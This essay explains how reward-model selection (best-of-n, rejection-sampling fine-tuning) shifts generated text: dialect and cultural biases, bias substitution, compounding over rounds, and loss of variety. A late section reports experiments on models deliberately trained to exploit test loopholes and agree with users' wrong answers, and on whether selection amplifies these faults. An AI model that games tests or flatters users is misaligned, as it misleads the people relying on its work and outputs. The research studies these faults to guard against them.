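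All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher on average than the African American Language translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They scored mainstream answers higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. They were also less accurate at telling good answers from bad ones in the translations, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For example, when the mainstream version of a prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down, one model correctly chose a sympathetic reply that advised seeing a vet. In the translated version, it chose a bare refusal.

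The pattern disappeared when Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs in which people had rewritten African American Language in mainstream English. Six models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine to the originals, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs had no prompts and were mostly tweets, which are unlike the answers reward models usually score. But the people who checked one of the two sets of rules used for the machine translations rated the naturalness of its output at only 3 out of 5, so in that test the models may have been penalising awkward text as well as dialect.

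A later study found no consistent direction either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten had a significant overall preference, but its direction depended on the subject. Averaged over the models, the standard version scored higher on algorithm problems, and the African American version scored higher on logic and planning problems. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Single words found only in the dialects scored higher than words found only in standard English, so a general penalty on dialect vocabulary can't explain the results.

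Only the question's dialect varied in that experiment. If a prompt in dialect lowered every candidate's score equally, best-of-n would still select the same candidate, but a threshold filter could discard more answers to people who write in dialect.

The translated answers in Mire and colleagues' experiment are closer to the drafts that best-of-n compares. But if the generator never writes in African American Language, selection can't remove it. The risk is greater when a tool helps someone write a document in their own voice, such as a witness statement or a letter to a community newspaper, and only some of the drafts keep that voice.

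### Culture and values carried over from the base model

A filter can also favour the assumptions of one culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark covering ten cultures and their languages. For each of 8,576 prompts, the reward model must pick the one answer out of four that suits the given culture. To create most of the contrast between good and bad answers, the researchers gave the models that wrote the answers notes about the right culture for the good ones and about a different culture for the bad ones.

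The best reward model tested, a large general language model, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Every model did well on safety. Questions about values, taken from the World Values Survey, were the hardest, and results on them varied most between cultures. The researchers found that most models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on what the answer said about it. A filter like this might rank a business letter to a Japanese client that mentions Japanese customs above one that follows them without mentioning them.

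Some of a reward model's preferences come from its base language model and predate any training on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built from two families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used each model's scores to rank possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". On average, five of the ten top-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement.

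The researchers found the same split in the original language models' word probabilities. They also trained new reward models from both families on the same data with the same settings. Training narrowed the gap, but the two came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. In one pair of existing models, the gap remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a training method that may preserve more of the base model. A firm that adapted a reward model with a few thousand comparisons of its own letters would probably leave such preferences largely in place.

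The tests used single words, so we don't know whether this affects whole documents. It might matter in a reference letter, where one draft stresses what an employee achieved and another how she treated her colleagues. Two firms with the same generator and training data could, without intending to, send noticeably different references because they built their reward models from different model families.

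Reward models can also respond to the style of particular generators. Fein and colleagues compared reward scores with how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some models they reached 0.2 to 0.4. A firm that selects among drafts from several generators may be selecting partly for one generator's characteristic phrasing.

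### When a preference is justified

Some of these changes are harmless or useful. A longer letter may score higher because it includes the appeal deadline, and a list may be the clearest way to set out the steps of an appeal. "Reasonable excuse" is jargon in a letter to a client but the correct term in a memo to another tax lawyer. Readers may also have good reasons to expect a particular register. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language gave lower ratings for trustworthiness and suitability to its role to a chatbot that used it than to one that used standard English.

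This is a good reason not to treat every shift in length or format as a fault. But a preference that holds on average can be wrong for a particular document. For example, lists suit instructions better than condolence letters, and a reward model trained mainly on chat answers may not have learned that difference.

Best-of-n can also turn a majority preference into near uniformity. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample, annotators choosing between an answer with a list and one without a list preferred the one without about a third of the time. A reward model that learned to give lists a consistent bonus would not reproduce that split. As the number of drafts grew, more of the selected letters would contain lists, including letters for readers who prefer prose.

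A firm can test whether a reward model favors useful content or just length by scoring three versions of the same letter: the original, one with the appeal deadline added, and one with the same number of words added but no new information. The model is responding to content if the score rises only for the version with the deadline, and to length if it rises equally for both longer versions. The firm should use several dozen letters and ask readers who know that kind of document to judge them as well.

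### From biased scores to changed text

A bias measured in matched pairs can overstate how much selection changes the text, because researchers exaggerate the feature to make it measurable. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the jargon version of a sentence about exercise mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". Eight drafts from one generator would rarely differ that much.

Across a whole collection, long answers may score higher because some questions need long answers. A developer choosing among answers to one question learns little from a correlation measured this way. Fein and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between length and score separately for each of 512 chat requests, with 64 candidates per request. Its average size across the five reward models was only 0.10.

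If length and score are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 64 scores is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. With this correlation of 0.10, the selected answer's length should differ from the average by 0.10 × 2.34, or 0.23 standard deviations. For letters that average 300 words with a standard deviation of 60, that is about 14 words, which few readers would notice or mind. In the chat experiment by Gui and colleagues, best-of-8 also barely changed the length of answers.

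Length is the easiest feature to measure, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for hedging, flattery or dialect in selected letters, reports or opinions. Selection probably changes these features too, because the scores are biased, but the size of the changes is unknown. Even a small average change in hedging could matter, because a single missing caveat can mislead a patient or client.

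### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The obvious response is to retrain the reward model on examples that discourage the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model further to prefer the original chosen answer over the altered one. Averaged over the five features, the model's rate of disagreement with people on matched pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while its results on RewardBench barely changed.

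Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so there was no bias to correct. The method puts the feature only in the worse answer of each new pair, which teaches the model to penalise it even where it is appropriate.

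Fein and colleagues' method needs no retraining. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal representation, a long list of numbers, over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the list of numbers for a new text, the score then uses

h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This made all five reward models less hostile to hedging. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and score in the best-of-64 test from 0.10 to 0.04. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

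Correcting the score for one feature can make the filter select more strongly for another. Suppose a score equals a letter's quality plus half its length plus half its confidence, all in standard deviations. Suppose also that quality is independent of the other two, but length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 because caveats make letters longer and less confident. Best-of-16 then changes the average letter as follows.

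| Score used for selection | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | +1.58 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Length removed from the score | +1.58 | −0.39 | +0.79 |

In the original score, the reward for length partly offsets the reward for confidence. Removing the reward for length makes the selected letters shorter than average and doubles the shift towards confidence. A developer who checked only that the score no longer rewards length would think the correction had worked and miss the larger shift towards confidence.

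Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a similar shift in reinforcement learning. They trained a small chat model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting zero, four or eight points from the score for every 100 tokens, and ran each version four times. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change during training, so the penalty caused the shift.

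Best-of-n would probably produce a smaller shift than reinforcement learning, but the cause would be the same. Features such as length and confidence are correlated, and selection favors whatever the corrected score still rewards.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of texts can't show whether the correction worked. A successful correction, a shift to another bias and a correction that lowers quality can all give identical test results, even if the testers know the true quality of every text. The outcomes differ only in the texts that selection or training then produces. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

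They recommend using the corrected reward model for selection or training with at least two generators, then measuring the output's length, confidence and flattery as well as its correctness. For best-of-n, a firm that has kept its rejected drafts can do this without generating new letters. It can score the same batches with the old and corrected reward models and compare the drafts each one selects.

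## Training on selected text and the loss of variety

A firm that uses a filter only to choose which letter to send can turn it off and get the generator's ordinary drafts back. Once a developer has trained the generator on the selected letters, turning off the filter no longer restores those drafts, and any further round of selection starts from the retrained generator's drafts.

### From kept drafts to a new generator

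In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer trains the generator on the kept drafts as if people had written them, and may then repeat the cycle with the new generator. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the models whose developers used repeated rejection sampling or best-of-n selection.

During training, the software takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each kept draft, and adjusts the weights to lower the average. If f(y) is the share of text y among the kept drafts and q(y) is the model's probability of writing it, that average is

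−Σ f(y) log q(y) = H(f) + KL(f, q)

H(f), the entropy of the kept drafts, measures how unpredictable they are. Training can't change it, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, which means that q equals f. If 83% of the kept letters open with sympathy, the loss is lowest when the model opens 83% of its letters that way. Reaching that share took eight drafts and a filter in the earlier example, but the trained model reaches it with one unfiltered draft.

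Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the output more than fine-tuning on kept drafts does. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute this to the direction in which each method measures divergence. Fine-tuning averages over the kept drafts, while reinforcement learning in effect averages over the model's own output. Suppose the kept letters are of three kinds, in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model never writes the third kind but keeps the other two in proportion. Its fine-tuning loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a fifth of the training letters. Averaged over the model's own output, the divergence is only 0.22 nats, so reinforcement learning can drop a whole kind of letter with little penalty.

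Kruszewski and colleagues tested a family of methods between these two extremes on formal mathematical proofs. The methods closer to fine-tuning were the most likely to find a proof within 256 attempts, while those closer to reinforcement learning were the most likely to find one in a single attempt.

### How small preferences compound

A single threshold can remove most of one kind of document, as it did with the refusal letters earlier. If it accepts 50% of routine letters and 5% of difficult legal opinions, a collection split evenly between the two becomes 91% letters. The generator is then trained least on the documents it writes worst, or on those the reward model scores low for some other reason. If the developer draws the next round's prompts from this corpus and the acceptance rates stay the same, letters will make up 99% of the documents accepted in that round.

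Counting each surviving opinion ten times would restore the balance, but the generator would train on the same few opinions repeatedly. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document works better, as does generating ten times as many opinions. If the rejected opinions really were bad, though, neither method will supply good ones, and the developer needs opinions written by lawyers.

The effect of selection also compounds within one kind of document. Suppose 20% of drafts open with sympathy and the filter accepts them twice as often as the rest. The odds of a sympathetic opening start at 1 to 4 and double with each round of filtering and training, so the share rises to 33% after one round, 50% after two and 67% after three. Likewise, if 80% of drafts mention some doubt about the appeal and the filter accepts them half as often as the rest, the share falls to 67%, then 50%, then 33%.

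Repeating best-of-n compounds its effect. If a letter ranks above a fraction F of the original drafts, the best of n drafts ranks below it with probability Fⁿ. If a generator is then trained to reproduce those winners exactly, a second round raises this probability to the power n, giving F^(n²). Three rounds of best-of-8 therefore have the same effect as a single best-of-512, with a divergence of about 5.2 nats, but need only 24 drafts per prompt. A developer who avoids best-of-512 for fear of selecting overrated drafts can still get the same result from three smaller rounds.

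This assumes that the reward model stays the same and that training reproduces the selected texts exactly. Collecting new human judgements between rounds, as Stiennon and colleagues did, makes it possible to correct a preference in the reward model before it compounds.

### Where repeated selection leads

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves what happens if the cycle continues indefinitely. In the paper's model, the generator writes K candidates, a person picks one, and the next generator learns the distribution of the picked texts exactly. The person follows an extended Bradley–Terry rule, picking each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward.

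If exp(r) is twice as large for letters that open with sympathy, choosing between two candidates raises their share from 20% to 25%, then 32%, then 39% over three rounds. With a very large number of candidates, the odds double every round, as in the example above, and t rounds produce the exponentially tilted distribution with β equal to 1/t. Each round therefore lowers the penalty for moving away from the original text, even though no setting has changed.

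In every round, the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The average can stop rising only when no variance is left, so in the long run every text the model writes has the highest reward that the original model could reach.

Letters with equal rewards can still differ. The final distribution consists of the original model's top-scoring texts, in their original proportions. If 20% of drafts get full marks on a checklist, all of them survive, but if every letter has a different score, only the highest-scoring one does. A very finely graded score therefore leaves less variety in the long run than a coarse one, even though it looks more informative.

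The proof assumes perfect learning and fixed preferences. Ferbach and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial data and small images, not text, and found that selecting by a classifier's confidence introduced biases into the output.

The result changes if every round also includes reference data, which can be human work or unselected output from the original model. The average reward still ends up higher than in the reference data, but the divergence from that data stays bounded. The table applies their formula to the sympathetic openings, assuming that 20% of the reference letters have them and that selection doubles the odds each round.

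| Rounds | Selected letters only | 10% reference letters | 50% reference letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 32% | 27% |
| 3 | 67% | 58% | 34% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 84% | 37% |

When reference letters make up half the mix, the share settles at 37%. When they make up a tenth, it settles at 84%, so a small proportion of them prevents complete uniformity but still allows a large shift. Reference letters also hold back improvements. If the favoured feature were a correct appeal deadline, almost two thirds of the letters would lack it under the 50% mix. The firm should therefore make sure that the reference letters give the deadline before adding them.

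### When readers adapt as well

Readers' preferences may change over time. An accountant who reads hundreds of filtered letters may come to see their style as normal. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add this change to the model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. After each round, readers' preferences move partway towards the average features of the generator's latest output, and these new preferences determine the next selection.

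If readers' preferences change and training includes no reference data, any type of text can end up as the only one, with readers preferring it to everything else. Which type this is depends on the starting point, and it may just be the one the generator already wrote most often, whereas with fixed preferences it is at least the one readers originally liked best. As preferences changed, a firm that surveyed its accountants every year would find them increasingly satisfied and might conclude that the letters were improving.

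Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", but they prove it only for cases where the winning type already makes up more than three quarters of the output and readers' preferences are already close to that type. Their theorem doesn't show that a slight initial advantage is enough.

The proof shows that, with enough reference data, the system reaches the same final state from any starting point. At a moderate setting for how sharply readers choose, the bound in the proof allows one round of selection to magnify a difference between two starting points up to 139 times. Under that bound, the difference is certain to shrink only if selected text makes up less than 1% of the training data. Much less reference data may be enough in practice. In the table above, the share settles even when 90% of the letters are selected, though the preferences there are fixed. The researchers ran experiments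 with image generators and with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news text.

### Faults that selection reduced or amplified

Africa and Mani tested whether training on selected drafts reduces or worsens a model's existing faults. They first trained small models to each have one of four faults: exploiting loopholes in tests, giving harmful advice on many subjects, relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, or agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy). Each faulty model wrote several drafts per prompt, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the best, and the researchers trained the faulty model on the selected drafts. They did 20 runs for each fault.

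The researchers also trained models on one unscored draft per prompt, written at zero temperature. This comparison is needed because training a model on its own drafts can change it even without selection. The table shows the number of runs in which each fault became less frequent and the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | Selected: runs improved | Selected: average change | Unselected: runs improved | Unselected: average change |
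|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Harmful advice | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Misleading cue | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

The first two faults became less frequent after training on drafts selected by the reward model, but they fell slightly more after training on unselected drafts (last two columns), so there is no sign that selection helped. Sycophancy is the only fault whose average change went in opposite directions with and without selection. It became less frequent in only two of the runs with selection, which would be very unlikely if the training had no effect on it.

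However, the average increase in sycophancy was small, and the two sets of drafts were also generated at different temperatures, which might explain part of the gap. The sycophancy test used only arithmetic questions, in which a user suggests a wrong greatest common divisor and asks if it is right. A client who wrongly believes that her illness will cancel the penalty presents a similar problem, but the correct reply is harder to judge.

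The starting model may matter more than the filter. In related tests, where the score came from the model itself or from simple consistency checks, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in a Llama model without instruction training. It fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Most drafting tools use models trained to follow instructions, so they may be less exposed to this risk.

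Africa and Mani also prove that if higher-scoring drafts are more likely to have a fault, best-of-n makes the fault more common, and comparing more drafts never reduces it. A firm can check for this before training by sorting a few hundred drafts by score and counting how many in each tenth of the ranking have the fault. Even if the fault is about equally common at every score, training may still change how often it appears, as happened in most of the researchers' tests.

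### Two kinds of sameness

A generator can lose variety in two ways. Its drafts for one prompt may become alike, which leaves a filter little to choose from. Its letters to different clients may also become alike, which clients won't notice but a court, a regulator or anyone training a model on the letters might. A generator has only the first problem if it writes a different letter for each client but repeats that letter in every draft for the same client, and mainly the second if it picks at random from the same ten templates for everybody.

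*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety within a prompt by the probability that two independent answers match. One divided by that probability gives an effective number of choices. If four openings are equally common, the probability is 0.25 and the effective number is four. If one opening rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the effective number drops to 1.9, although all four are still in use. Whole letters almost never match exactly, so for them the paper uses average similarity instead.

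By this measure, selection can increase variety at first, when it favours something uncommon. In the example where the odds of a sympathetic opening double each round, the effective number of openings starts at 1.5, because most letters open without sympathy. It rises to 1.8 after one round and 2.0 after two, then falls back to 1.8 after three and almost to one after ten. A developer who measured variety only after the first or second round would see an improvement and miss the later decline.

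### Evidence that post-training narrows writing

Li, Zhu and colleagues measured both kinds of sameness in fiction in *Narrative Flattening* (2026). They took four versions of OLMo, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. They gave each version the beginnings of stories from *The New Yorker*, from a collection written to prompts in workshops, and from a public website, and compared the continuations with the human originals.

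For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model, before chat training, varied about six times as much in style from story to story as the human writers did. Training on example answers reduced this variation to 0.84 times the human level, and further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced it to about half the human level. Variation among five continuations of the same opening also fell, to 0.83 times the base model's level after the first stage and roughly 0.4 times after the second. A final stage, which rewarded checkable answers, changed little.

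The model also stopped adapting its style to its source. The human continuations of *New Yorker* stories differed sharply in style from those of the other two collections, by up to 0.61 on the researchers' measure, while the final model's continuations of the three collections differed by at most 0.01. Neutral sentences rose from 29% in the human *New Yorker* continuations to 45% in the model's, and sentences expressing conflict fell from 20% to 7.5%. The same effect in professional text may make condolence letters, audit reports and legal opinions sound alike, but nobody has measured this in the same way.

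Some of the narrowing was probably desirable, since the base model's style varied far more than people's, and a consistent, neutral tone is more useful to a client than to a reader of short stories. The study can't show how much a reward model would contribute, because none of the stages was best-of-n selection. Training on preference pairs comes closest, since it also favours the kind of answer annotators choose, and it coincided with the largest drop in variety among answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues say their results show where the change happens but not what causes it.

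One possible cause is typicality bias, a tendency of annotators to prefer familiar wording. According to a summary by Skobelev and colleagues, *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, found that annotators tended to favour answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A reward model that predicted these annotators perfectly would reproduce this bias, so collecting more comparisons from them wouldn't remove it.

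Typicality bias makes common text more common, even among drafts of equal quality. Suppose a letter's score is its quality plus α log p, where p is the probability of the generator writing it. The tilted distribution then multiplies p by exp((α log p)/β), giving p^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, tilting squares and rescales every probability, which affects whole letters the way halving the temperature affects single tokens. In that case, if three equally good letters have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the most common one rises to 78% after one round and 94% after three rounds with the same score.

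The evidence is mixed. Skobelev and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries, both within and across prompts, but found no meaningful difference for general instructions. It is unclear whether letters and reports behave more like summaries or like responses to general instructions.

### Keeping more than the best draft

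The clearest evidence that keeping a single draft can reduce variety comes from programming. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write low-level programs for graphics chips. In preliminary experiments, they generated several programs per task, tested them automatically, and kept only the best. The entropy of the model's output fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, and the model began to reuse a few templates.

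The fall is larger than the mathematics of best-of-n alone would predict. A likely reason is that the training data contained only one answer per task. A model trained on the same answer in every pass through the data can lower its loss by memorising it, and nothing in the data shows that other answers would have been acceptable.

Cheng and colleagues then kept all the programs that passed the tests, grouped them by structure and technique, and chose four to eight per task to represent the groups. On each training pass, the software picked one of these at random as the example. A firm could group letters by how they open, the order of their points and how much they explain. Programs that pass their tests are probably correct, but a letter may pass a score threshold only because it was overrated, so a lawyer or accountant should check the essential facts before the firm groups the letters.

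Anil and colleagues analyse a related rule, which they used to keep generated molecules varied. It treats acceptable samples with the same structure as duplicates and keeps one from each group. If eight letters pass the filter and six share a template, the rule keeps one of the six and both of the others. The template's share falls from 75% to a third, while the share of each unusual letter rises from 12.5% to a third. If a letter is unusual because it gives the wrong deadline, that mistake becomes more common too.

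### Restoring variety with human text

Training on human data can restore lost variety. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on people's answers to three large surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. Before training, three of the models repeated survey answers more often than people did, with typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough human data, all four came close to the human level. On the programming problems, some models were initially less varied than people and others more varied, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

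This result is consistent with the evidence that training narrows a model's output, though the two are sometimes contrasted. Fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its training data. Variety therefore recovers when the model is trained on human answers, but a model trained on the best-scoring drafts from a generator with little variety learns to produce just as little.

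Skobelev and colleagues prove that the human and model collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between human and model text. A model can get close enough to human text for this bound to be useful on a survey question with a few possible answers. The bound guarantees very little for whole letters, since it allows any difference once the divergence reaches one nat. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether fine-tuning restores variety in professional prose.

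A firm's best source of human text is its archive of letters written before it used a drafting tool. Later letters may already have the traits the filter selects for, so adding them would do much less to counter the drift. Without such an archive, a firm can limit further drift by adding unselected drafts from the original generator, but these can't supply styles that the generator never produced.

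The firm can measure both kinds of sameness with a set of prompts that it keeps out of training. To check whether drafts for one client have become more alike, it can generate eight drafts for each of 50 requests with both the old and the new generator. To check whether letters to different clients have become more alike, it can generate one draft for each of 200 requests and compare the set with 200 archived letters of the same kinds. The firm should repeat both measurements after every round, at the same temperature.
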